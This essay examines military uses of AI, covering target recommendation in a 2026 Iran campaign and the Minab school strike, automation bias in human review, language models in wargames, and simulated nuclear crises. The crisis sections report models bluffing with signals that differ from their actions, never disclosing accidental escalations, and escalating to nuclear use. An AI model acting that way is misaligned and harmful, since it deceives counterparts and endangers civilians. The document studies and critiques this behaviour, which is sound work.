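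Maven's first large test was the American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Claude, Anthropic's language model, runs inside Maven. According to Air Force Times, Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the campaign while fighting Anthropic in court.

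American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. News reports disagree about how many of these came from software. Air Force Times, relying on the Washington Post, writes that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that period, while The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The lower figure is safer because The Decoder may have taken the number of targets hit as the number suggested. Neither figure shows how often people rejected a suggestion.

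The legal justifications that the software drafts deserve more attention than they have received. For a lawyer, checking a fluent argument for a target's legality is a different task from constructing one from the evidence. If the software has the wrong facts about a building, its justification will repeat them and may still read well.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The building had once been part of the neighboring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, but Iran had since walled it off and used it openly as a school.

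The press reported preliminary findings of the US military's inquiry within two weeks. According to The New York Times (2026), American forces hit the school by mistake while striking the base, because officers at Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019. The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst's note went unseen because the military's systems weren't connected. The original error was therefore human, and it was already years old when it reached Maven.

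The public account of AI's role comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg about the inquiry. The school was entered into Maven with other possible targets, still labelled as a military facility, and came out among the targets recommended for the first day. Some people at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The officials also blamed the short time for finalising targets and cuts to civilian-protection staff. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

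Another account suggests that relying on the machine was only part of the problem. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, those officials were trying to save time, not trusting the computer too much. The two accounts are compatible if some people dismissed the alerts while others, later in the process, assumed that a target still on the list had passed every check.

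Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quoted sources who blamed people, and David Petraeus, a former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had decided with help from AI. Both claims are consistent with what the officials told Bloomberg. A person approved the strike, acting on a recommendation that rested on a false label. Nobody has established that AI picked out the school on its own, or that a staff without Maven would have caught the mistake.

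In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said the Pentagon planned to delay its report until after the elections. An official said the investigation was continuing. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law requires whether or not a computer was involved.

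### Do people simply follow the machine?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the two accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They describe a cascade of human and machine errors that began with an automated aid's mistake and worsened because the units' established practice was to default to the automatic settings. Their organisation had taught the crews to rely on the machine, so doing so didn't necessarily mean they were gullible.

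Accidents can't show how common automation bias is, because nobody investigates cases where the operator caught the error. Horowitz and Kahn tried to measure it in a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, did five practice rounds, and then classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, participants received advice from either a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm", described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer. The remaining answers received no advice and served as a control.

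People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a little, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

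But switching doesn't by itself show bias, since it is sensible to take good advice. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has no reason to prefer their own answer to a computer's, so the experiment is better evidence of who trusts AI than of how a trained analyst would treat it.

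*What is Human in Judgment?* gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point in 2025 and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. It counted only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 percent of these trials, and the survey group did so in 9.0 percent. The cadets had also done much better in practice, 77 percent correct against 52 percent, so they may have resisted bad advice because they could see that it was bad. A statistical model that allows for practice scores still predicts that cadets would follow the AI less often when it was wrong, 8.3 percent of the time against 18.2 percent for the survey group.

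That is encouraging, though an 8 percent failure rate would be high if the picture showed a school. The cadets were volunteers on an introductory course, not serving officers, nobody was rushing them, and the surveys took place three years apart. Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, although some of them may have been confident in their own answers rather than suspicious of the machine.

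Rejecting a machine's correct assessment can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after its crew overrode the ship's combat system, which according to *What is Human in Judgment?* had correctly identified a civilian airliner. Merely instructing officers to distrust software would not have saved the passengers.

Older research reviewed in the cadet study found that people make more automation errors with a system that is nearly always right than with one whose accuracy varies. After 500 good proposals in a row, checking the next one feels like a waste of time, and as the software improves, its reviewers get less practice at catching its mistakes.

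### Eight minutes or 48 seconds

Suppose that software proposes 300 targets a day and a person must approve every strike. Five reviewers who each work an eight-hour shift have 2,400 minutes between them, or eight minutes per target. If a better program then proposes 3,000 targets a day, and the staff and rules stay the same, the reviewers have 48 seconds per target.

Most targets get less review time than the average suggests, because hard cases take much longer than easy ones. If four of the 300 targets need the five hours that the slowest Israeli reviews took, half of the day's review time is gone, and the other 296 get about four minutes each. At 3,000 targets, a reviewer who spends five hours on one case uses up the average time for 375. A long queue therefore puts reviewers under pressure to approve targets with little scrutiny, even if no commander demands it.

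How long a review should take depends on what it has to include. A review counts as a decision if a bad proposal would probably have failed it. So the reviewer needs to see the evidence behind the label and when it was collected, because a score of 87 percent or the words "naval facility" doesn't show that the information is eight years old. Some of the evidence has to be independent of the software. An intercepted call doesn't confirm Lavender's score if Lavender used that call to calculate it. The reviewer also has to be able to reject the target, or delay approval until someone finds a newer picture, without wrecking a career or an operation.

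The review must also establish whether striking this person or building now would satisfy distinction and proportionality. Soldiers in Unit 8200 used face recognition to compare live photographs of people in their homes with stored images of Hamas members. The matches appeared accurate, the Post reports, but some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether these people were still active in the organisation. In Minab, other buildings on the block did belong to the Revolutionary Guard's navy and were a lawful target, according to Just Security's legal analysis. A reviewer who confirmed that the coordinates fell inside the old base would still have been wrong about the school.

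By this standard, a person who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male has not made a decision about that target. A person who has eight minutes, pictures marked with their dates and a real option to refuse could be making one. Forty-eight seconds might be enough for a radar transmitting from an airfield, but probably not for a man in an apartment building.

Commanders made decisions before any target reached a reviewer. They chose the threshold, the rules of engagement and the number of reviewers, and experts in law and AI warfare told +972 Magazine that the destruction in Gaza resulted from concerted human decisions. This is a good reason not to let commanders blame the software. But those earlier decisions don't mean that anyone judged whether a particular man belonged on the list, and the legal requirements of distinction and precautions apply to each attack.

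### Can a review be kept real?

Supporters of these systems reply that poor review is a management failure that better interfaces, training and spot checks can correct. The arithmetic partly supports them. Giving 3,000 targets eight minutes each takes fifty reviewers working eight hours each, which is few for an armed force that once needed two thousand people to run a targeting cell. Skilled analysts are scarce and some targets move, but an army that gives its reviewers 48 seconds per target has usually chosen to save on staff.

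There is moderate evidence that better interfaces help. *What is Human in Judgment?* summarises a 2025 review, which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding may increase misplaced trust. After the Minab strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public maps, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. This check would take little effort and might well have caught a school that operated openly. But if CNN's sources are right, the platform already had alerts about old data and people ignored them. An alert protects civilians only if the strike can't proceed until someone has dealt with the alert.

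The best available evidence for training comes from the cadets. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing, and whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Both responses were sensible, but the experiment can't show that West Point's teaching caused them, since the academy also selects its students. The training also evidently didn't stop cadets from rejecting good advice.

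Sampling has the clearest logic but the least public evidence. Each week, a supervisor could add 50 proposals known to be bad to the queue, with safeguards to prevent them from leading to strikes, and count how many the reviewers rejected. If a tenth of 3,000 daily proposals are wrong, reviewers who catch 90 percent of the bad ones let 30 through, while reviewers who catch 20 percent let 240 through. The approval rate would be high in both cases, so only the planted errors would reveal the difference. They would also give reviewers a reason to stay alert when the software is nearly always right. Neither Israel nor the United States has published such a catch rate, which makes their assurances about human judgement hard to test.

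The reviewer's job may soon change under American doctrine. The Pentagon revised its targeting manual in April 2026. According to Bloomberg, which obtained the manual, it warns against over-reliance on AI but also envisages systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Under monitoring, an attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, so a tired or distracted officer approves it by doing nothing. The cadet experiment couldn't test for that mistake because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

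## What do armed forces use AI for in wargames and planning?

The people who approve targets work within a campaign plan, and military staffs test such plans by playing them out in wargames. Some wargames let officers learn by watching their own campaign fail without losing anyone. Others are for exploring a problem that nobody has faced, such as a blockade of Taiwan. Increasingly, researchers also have many groups play the same game to test a hypothesis about how people behave. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) explain that games are most useful where real-world data is scarce. No two states have fought a nuclear war, so strategists have few other ways to study how leaders might act in one.

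In a wargame, the players' reasons matter as much as their moves. Cohen (2026) writes in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that good designers treat a game as an expensive, one-time research project, and that they may learn less from its ending than from the play that led to it.

In a typical game, two teams write orders and a panel of experts debates what happens, sometimes with the help of dice, according to War on the Rocks. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Wargaming in Multi-Domain Operations*, a paper from the German armed forces' planning office, Weller, Meltschack and Schwindling list the availability of such experts as one of the main limits on wargaming. A staff that wanted to vary five yes-or-no details of a scenario, such as whether Japan joins in, would have 32 versions to play. Playing each one ten times, at three days a game, would take 960 days.

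Computers have played some wargames since at least the 1980s, when the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, built a system whose computer players followed hand-written rules. Such rules suit games with a fixed menu of moves, but in many strategic games players may do anything that is possible in real life. Language models can handle these games because they read and write free text. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, introduced Snow Globe, a free program in which a person or a model can fill each role. They work at IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies.

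### One turn in the Taiwan Strait

Suppose China's coast guard has spent twelve days stopping merchant ships bound for Taiwan, and an American military staff wants to know whether warships could escort gas tankers into port.

AI can write the scenario that a wargame starts from. In Snow Globe, a user types a short prompt, and the model writes the opening situation, lists the leaders involved and drafts "injects", the plot developments that organisers introduce during play. In *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory describes a similar tool of its own, which automates much of the design and setup of a game. Wood and colleagues report that NATO has experimented with generated injects to see how allies react to political ambiguity.

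In the Taiwan game, the model might write an opening in which a Chinese cutter rams a tanker and six sailors drown. It can produce twenty more in a few minutes, but all twenty might start with a collision or a shooting. The staff would then never play a scenario in which insurers withdraw their cover and the tankers stop coming, even though no ship has been boarded. Panda and Reddie point out that the published literature on nuclear strategy has much more about threats than about how to de-escalate a war. A model trained on that literature may leave the same gaps in its scenarios, and a staff that has played twenty of them will probably think it has considered a wide range.

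The staff's officers then play the American side and order two destroyers to escort three tankers into the port of Kaohsiung. A model plays the Chinese leadership. Snow Globe sends the model the record of the game so far, a written description of its character, and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" In the model's reply, the coast guard will block the harbour mouth while the navy declares a live-fire zone behind it.

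Hogan and Brennen write that a small group may need twenty minutes or more for one of their exercises, which the program finished in under a minute on an ordinary graphics card. It is less clear whether a model can play an adversary well. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) tested this in a NATO crisis game set in the Arctic, and notes that researchers have paid far more attention to AI as a decision aid than as an adversary.

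Hogan and Brennen also simulated a fictional border crisis 20 times with each of three pairs of leaders. War broke out once when both leaders were doves, four times when one was a hawk, and 14 times when both were hawks. They warn against trusting the raw frequencies but conclude that repeated games can show how personalities affect outcomes. However, the hawks were told to pursue their goals even if this meant starting a war, so the experiment mostly shows that the model followed its instructions. Whoever writes such a prompt also has to guess whether China's leaders resemble the character in it. Cohen adds that a model has no grudge against the organiser or liking for particular players, and that such human oddities help a game resemble a real conflict.

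An adjudicator must now combine the two plans. Snow Globe prompts the model to turn them into one narrative and to "Include unexpected consequences." The model might write that a nervous Chinese gunner fires on a destroyer, which sinks his cutter. In a second run, the tankers might turn back. Both outcomes are plausible, but in the first, neither player ordered anyone to shoot. An analyst who only counts how many games end in war would miss that the adjudicator started this one. The adjudicator may also have started the war in the Snow Globe game where both leaders had orders to avoid war at all costs. Hogan and Brennen found that the model sometimes invented new plans for the players while judging their old ones.

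Using one model as both player and adjudicator makes the problem worse. If the model gets the behavior of Chinese captains wrong when playing China, it will probably repeat the error when ruling on the results of a move, with no one else there to challenge it.

Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* partly addresses the problem of adjudication. A language model translates orders written in plain English into inputs for a physics-based combat simulation, which calculates the result. Analysts can trace why a missile reached a destroyer or fell short, but the physics can't determine how people react, such as whether a gunner panics.

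Finally, someone has to write up the game. Snow Globe's model can answer narrow questions about the record, such as whether anyone consulted a lawyer, and broad ones about the lessons. For the Taiwan game, it might report that two of the three tankers got through and recommend two destroyers for each convoy. It might also leave out a logistics officer's half-hour argument that Guam needed those destroyers more, which ended when a captain overruled her. A commander who reads only the summary would then miss what may have been the most useful part of the game.

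### What the Pentagon has announced

The US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, published an AI strategy in January with seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and its "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops", meaning that simulation results should go back to the people who develop systems and those who run operations. Another, Agent Network, covers AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

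In its press release, the Department of War promised each project a single accountable leader and aggressive timelines. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes the strategy as a six-page document and the Pentagon's third such strategy in four years. The document shows what the department wants, but it is not evidence that any staff has used Ender's Foundry to choose a plan.

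Thunderforge, a project to bring language models into military planning, has got further. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it, DefenseScoop (2025) reported. Anduril and Microsoft supply other parts of the system. It is meant to help the American commands responsible for the Pacific and Europe write campaign plans and divide resources across a theatre, according to Defense One (2025). The largest gain may be time saved on logistics. Collecting and analysing the logistics data for an operation can take hundreds of hours on the Pentagon's old computers, according to The Maritime Executive (2025), citing Breaking Defense.

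That June, the Pacific command said it was about to use its Thunderforge work in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its headquarters faces a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, an official at the command, said its staff had not had help from online AI tools before, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). He spoke before the exercise, so his remark is good evidence that the plan was firm but doesn't show how well the tools worked.

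Johns Hopkins APL announced its GenWar Lab in October 2025 and expected to open a dedicated building in 2026. In its tabletop games, AI agents play advisers and enemy leaders alongside human players. Edward White, who leads that work, said users could "run potentially hundreds of wargames in a matter of days". According to the trade site NextGen Defense, the laboratory is also adapting GenWar to run on classified networks, which would let it use sensitive data about how adversaries behave.

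There is much less public evidence about other countries. *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, an American study from 2024, claims that adversaries of the United States are shifting towards AI in wargaming to improve their decisions. This is an outside assessment, and it doesn't establish that any of them lets a machine command in an exercise, let alone in war.

### What happened in a classroom

The fullest account of actual use comes from the US Army War College, which trains senior officers. In September 2025, three of its staff wrote in War Room, the college's online journal, that a few seminars had wargamed a Chinese invasion of Taiwan over three days, with a language model helping the faculty decide the outcomes of players' moves.

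Student teams submitted a map and a written plan, usually five to ten pages long. The adjudicators discussed the likely results and loaded both plans into the model, along with the scenario book and course readings. The model identified where the plans clashed, recommended an outcome and generated a timeline of events. For large battles, the faculty decided who won and the model only estimated the losses. In one turn, its output described a failed Chinese landing in the south, with about 70 percent of two amphibious brigades lost. The students received a detailed report within an hour.

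The instructors had to edit out invented details, and they sometimes changed outcomes to make students deal with a particular problem. They considered the game a success, which is fair for a class, because students can still plan around a wrong loss figure. An analyst who wanted to know whether the landing would fail would have more reason to worry, because a figure like 70 percent looks calculated even when a model has estimated it from a list of units.

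The adjudicators had also given the model no criteria for picking a winner. It used three of its own, including how well a plan combined different kinds of forces and how it treated allies, and the staff noticed that these matched the curriculum. The model had been given the curriculum, so the match was to be expected. It may have rewarded plans for sounding like the course, and a student who was right to depart from the textbook could have lost.

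The official software, a government version of Ask Sage, kept freezing and losing information, so the groups switched to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, often on the instructors' own paid subscriptions. The authors worried that even unclassified games could reveal how American officers think, and asked for a capable model on a closed network. People evidently adopt these tools before their organisation can supply them safely, much as office workers do.

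The college's experiments are part of a wider effort. Wilcox and Metcalf write in *AI Command and Staff* (2026) that the US Army has tried generative AI in planning events and command exercises for several years.

### From the game to the plan

A wargame can influence a war fought years later. American naval officers spent years between the world wars gaming with aircraft carriers and learned that these ships could fight independently of battleships. Their successors used the idea at Midway in 1942, according to *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026) by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group. Many officers had considered the idea over many exercises by then, and any of them could have objected.

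The new programmes shorten that path. MeriTalk reported that Thunderforge was announced as a system in which AI agents would both simulate wargames and "refine proposed courses of action". *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes an Army project that would let commanders simulate and generate courses of action during a live operation. The project is still in development, but Corbett thinks the early results show that the idea is feasible.

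In the Taiwan Strait scenario, suppose the staff has two plans. Plan A sends the tankers in with two destroyers, and plan B waits a week for Japanese escorts. The software plays each plan 1,000 times, and plan A works in 710 games and plan B in 640. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance. But if the adjudicating model has Chinese cutters give way nearly every time a destroyer approaches, plan A's whole lead might depend on that one assumption. Playing another 10,000 games would reduce random error but wouldn't correct the assumption, because every game shares it.

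The commander sees 71 percent against 64 and chooses A. If the cutters don't give way, he can truthfully say that his staff tested the plan a thousand times, and the software's maker can truthfully say that a human chose it, but nobody judged whether the cutters would move. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, makes a similar point about people who approve targets. In a War Room podcast, Wilcox and Metcalf, who teach at the War College, drew another warning from repeated games, that machines may rush people into decisions that turn out to be strategically disastrous.

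In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames. They expect language models to surpass human experts at strategic planning one day, but they still call for more research on safety and on explaining the models' output, because the models could influence large decisions.

Armed forces could act on that concern by borrowing the safety case from industries such as nuclear power, where an operator has to argue in writing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Before using a simulated result to support a real plan, staff would have to show that a different adjudicator, preferably a human panel judging a sample of the games, ranks the plans in the same order. They would also have to record what players ordered separately from what the adjudicator added, and give a human team a chance to look for options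 the model never produced. This seems a modest amount of work before ordering a ship to sail past Chinese warships, though most of it would be wasted on a classroom game.

### Many cheap games or a few human ones

The best argument for letting models play wargames is that people play too few games to find rare disasters. If a plan goes badly wrong in one game out of twenty, a staff that plays it three times has a 14 percent chance of seeing that happen at least once. A model that plays it 200 times should see it about ten times. League and Dawson, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, add that human results depend on the players' backgrounds and their physical and mental state on the day, and that games push people towards action more than real life does. They argue that even a well-funded programme of human games could not run enough experiments to account for these effects.

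Panda and Reddie reply that using only models as players in a wargame is a "category error", because it treats the game as a search for the best strategy when its purpose is to study how people judge under pressure. Games between models produce data about models rather than people. A similar concern predates language models. In 1979, Brewer and Blair argued that computer simulations of crisis decisions might mislead policymakers, according to *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024).

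The reply is strong against the 14 percent calculation, which assumes that the model's games go wrong as often as games between people would, and in the same ways. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues tested that kind of assumption by giving the same US-China crisis to national security experts and to language models, and found differences in behaviour. So ten disasters in 200 simulated games don't mean that a real convoy has a 5 percent chance of one.

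This objection is much weaker against using models to find ideas. If one of the 200 games shows that China could close the port of Kaohsiung by sinking an old freighter in the channel, officers can check the channel's depth themselves, regardless of where the idea came from. They can then put that move into a human game and watch how people respond. Panda and Reddie themselves think AI tools could help researchers gather data from human players.

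Panda and Reddie allow an exception, as does Cohen. They describe nuclear war as something humans would still control as of 2026, and Cohen says that models make little sense as players unless one expects them to replace people in strategic decisions. If a headquarters comes to rely on a model's advice in a crisis, the model's behavior in a game becomes evidence about one of the participants in that crisis.

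## How do language models act when they play a nuclear crisis?

Language models that play national leaders in simulated crises usually escalate. In the most discussed experiment, nearly every game reached the level at which a side uses a nuclear weapon. Much of the press coverage left out details that affect how worrying this is, such as which moves counted as nuclear use and whether a model chose them or a random accident caused them.

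The worry that automation could lead to nuclear use is older than language models. A policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) cites a 2021 study which found that heavily automated wargames were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

### Eight nations and fourteen days

In 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues published an influential early experiment with language models, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. A model led each of eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from peaceful diplomacy to a nuclear attack. The researchers tried five models. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), these included Meta's Llama-2 Chat and early versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

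To measure escalation, the researchers sorted the actions by severity, gave more severe ones much larger weights, and added up the weights of each nation's actions. This total shows whether a crisis is escalating but not how, because one attack can produce the same score as a long run of threats and arms purchases.

Most of the models escalated, according to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Some simulated nations entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no predictable pattern. The models are now several generations old, so these results are mostly of historical interest.

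### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, released a much more detailed experiment in February 2026, before peer review. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had the bigger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. The games lasted 329 turns in all and produced about 780,000 words of written reasoning, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026).

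Each turn, the model first reflects on the crisis, how far it can trust the other side, and how good its own judgement has been. It then forecasts the opponent's move, publicly signals what it intends to do, and privately chooses an action, which may differ from the signal. Both sides take these steps simultaneously, so neither sees the other's signal or action before choosing its own.

The models choose actions from an escalation ladder, a ranked list running from concession to all-out nuclear war. Payne's ladder has 30 rungs, and the models see each rung's description but not its score. Returning all forces to their starting positions scores 0, and all-out conventional war scores 100. Nuclear signalling (announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration) scores 125, and a limited strike with a tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapon scores 450. A threat to destroy major cities scores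 850, a final warning scores 950, and strategic nuclear war, an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres, scores 1000. The side that picks the higher rung gains territory, and a lead of five points wins outright, so the rules reward escalation.

Payne also added accidents. Each action at or above nuclear signalling has a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance of being moved one to three rungs up the escalation ladder by the program. The chance depends on how much risk of miscalculation the model has reported. The side that had the accident is told about it, but its opponent sees only the resulting action. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The models had been prompted to consider disclosing them, but none told its opponent that a move had been unintended.

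### The last turns of one game

In the Regime Survival scenario, each leader learns that the opponent wants to overthrow its government. The game lasts at most 20 turns, and whoever holds more territory at the end wins. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 played against Gemini.

On turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175), and did so. On turn 18, it announced a nuclear threat against Gemini's forces (350) but ordered only a large conventional offensive (80). Gemini could see both moves in its record of GPT-5.2's behaviour, and the second looked like a bluff.

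By turn 19, GPT-5.2 was behind and had almost no time left. It expected Gemini to launch a wider nuclear campaign. Gemini, quoted in a Substack post by Payne (2026), instead expected an all-out conventional mobilisation by an enemy "fearing my 95% nuclear superiority". GPT-5.2 signalled several tactical nuclear strikes (725) and then chose to launch them. It wrote that it would hit troops, supply points and artillery in the disputed area and avoid population centres.

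The accident rule then moved the action up three rungs, the largest slip it allows, which turned the strikes into an attack on Gemini's capital and cities and wiped Gemini out. If slips of one, two and three rungs are equally likely, the chance of a three-rung slip on any given move was at most 5 percent.

Payne presents this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint. But its signal on the final turn was honest, and Gemini couldn't have seen that signal in time because the moves were simultaneous. The bluff on turn 18 may have been part of a plan, or GPT-5.2 may have decided against carrying out its threat and then reversed that decision when time was running out. The model wrote its reasons before choosing, which makes them more informative than a later explanation but doesn't prove they caused the choice.

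### How many games went nuclear?

Each model appeared 14 times, counting its game against itself twice because it played both sides. The counts below follow from the percentages in Payne's paper.

| | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (14 appearances) | 14 (100%) | 12 (86%) | 9 (64%) | 0 |
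| Gemini 3 Flash (14 appearances) | 14 (100%) | 11 (79%) | 4 (29%) | 1 (7%) |
| GPT-5.2 (14 appearances) | 13 (93%) | 9 (64%) | 5 (36%) | 2 (14%) |
| At least one side (21 games) | 21 (100%) | 20 (95%) | 16 (76%) | 2 or 3 |

News reports gave conflicting figures. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reported tactical nuclear use in about 75 percent of games and strategic threats in about half. In the headline of the King's College statement, 95 percent was the share of games with nuclear signalling, but in Payne's comment lower on the same page it was the share with tactical use. Panda and Reddie gave 95 percent for both tactical use and signalling by at least one side.

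The paper reports that at least one side signalled in every game, and both sides did in 95 percent of them. Play also reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games. Live Science's lower figures probably come from averaging the three models' rates, which are per player. The models reached the tactical level in 32 of their 42 appearances (76 percent) and the level of a strategic threat in 18 (43 percent). A game counts as reaching a level if either player reaches it, so the rate per game must be at least as high as the rate per player.

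Even the 95 percent figure may be too high, a point missing from all of these accounts. Payne counts every action scored at 450 or above as tactical use, but two of the rungs above 450 are threats. A side that jumps straight to threatening the enemy's cities therefore counts as having used a nuclear weapon when it hasn't. According to an appendix, there were three times in the tournament when a side made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were in three separate games and no weapon went off later in any of them, nuclear weapons were actually used in 17 games, or 81 percent. So the true figure is between 81 and 95 percent, which is still very high.

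The table also counts outcomes, which sometimes differ from what the model chose. Both of GPT-5.2's strategic nuclear wars came from the accident rule. It had chosen 725 in the Regime Survival game and 950, the final warning, in the other. Some of the tactical use may be accidental too, since an accidental move up one rung turns a nuclear threat into a limited strike. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately, on turn 4 of a scenario in which intelligence suggested that the enemy was about to strike first. Live Science was wrong to write that no model did so voluntarily.

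Claude reached the tactical level in 12 appearances and GPT-5.2 in 9, but chance could easily produce that gap, and Payne says that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding. The tournament therefore doesn't support a reliable ranking of the models, though it is good evidence that all three will cross the nuclear threshold under these rules.

### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

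GPT-5.2 escalated much further and won much more often when the game had a deadline. Nine games had no deadline in the story and ran for up to 40 turns. In these, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models and reached the tactical level in one of six appearances. Its median peak was 175, which corresponds to moving tactical weapons forward. The other 12 games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. In these, GPT-5.2 won six of eight, reached the tactical level every time, and had a median peak of 900.

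A contest over mining rights shows how GPT-5.2's reasoning changed. The side holding more territory after turn 15 would get everything. On turn 15, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was behind and had no later turn in which to recover. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat. It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

The same model played an alliance crisis against itself with no deadline. Over 40 turns, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, although one was slowly losing territory. When Claude and Gemini played the same crisis, it escalated to a threat against cities within 16 turns. The rules therefore didn't make nuclear use unavoidable, though they did put a side at a disadvantage if it alone showed restraint.

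Payne suspects that training on human ratings taught GPT-5.2 a restraint that a deadline can override, but he has no access to OpenAI's training data. He also acknowledges that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deadlines. The games with deadlines used different scenarios, and in two of them the state itself might be destroyed. Some of the change in behavior may come from the scenarios rather than the deadlines.

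Which of the two it was matters less to anyone testing a model. A laboratory that had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have concluded that it was almost too cautious, and would have been badly wrong about its behaviour in the other games. Real crises tend to involve ultimatums and fears for the state's survival, often both at once.

### Bluffs, threats and concessions

Claude won the most games, eight of its twelve against other models. While the stakes were low, its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. Above 200 on the escalation ladder, its actions usually went beyond its signals, sometimes by several rungs. Opponents could see this in the record of its past moves but did not adjust. Claude often threatened cities but never went further. Gemini kept to its signals only half the time and won four games.

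The ladder has eight concessions below zero, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in more than 600 decisions. The mildest option they chose was returning all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9 percent of decisions. Payne's post says that losing models "escalated or died trying". That describes Claude and Gemini better than GPT-5.2, which lost several games while holding back.

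So a model would fight less but wouldn't give anything up. This would be a serious flaw in an adviser, because crises often end when each side gives up something it could have kept. In 1962 the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States quietly agreed to remove its own from Turkey. Payne's ladder has no rung for such a bargain, only for one-sided concessions, which a leader would have more reason to refuse.

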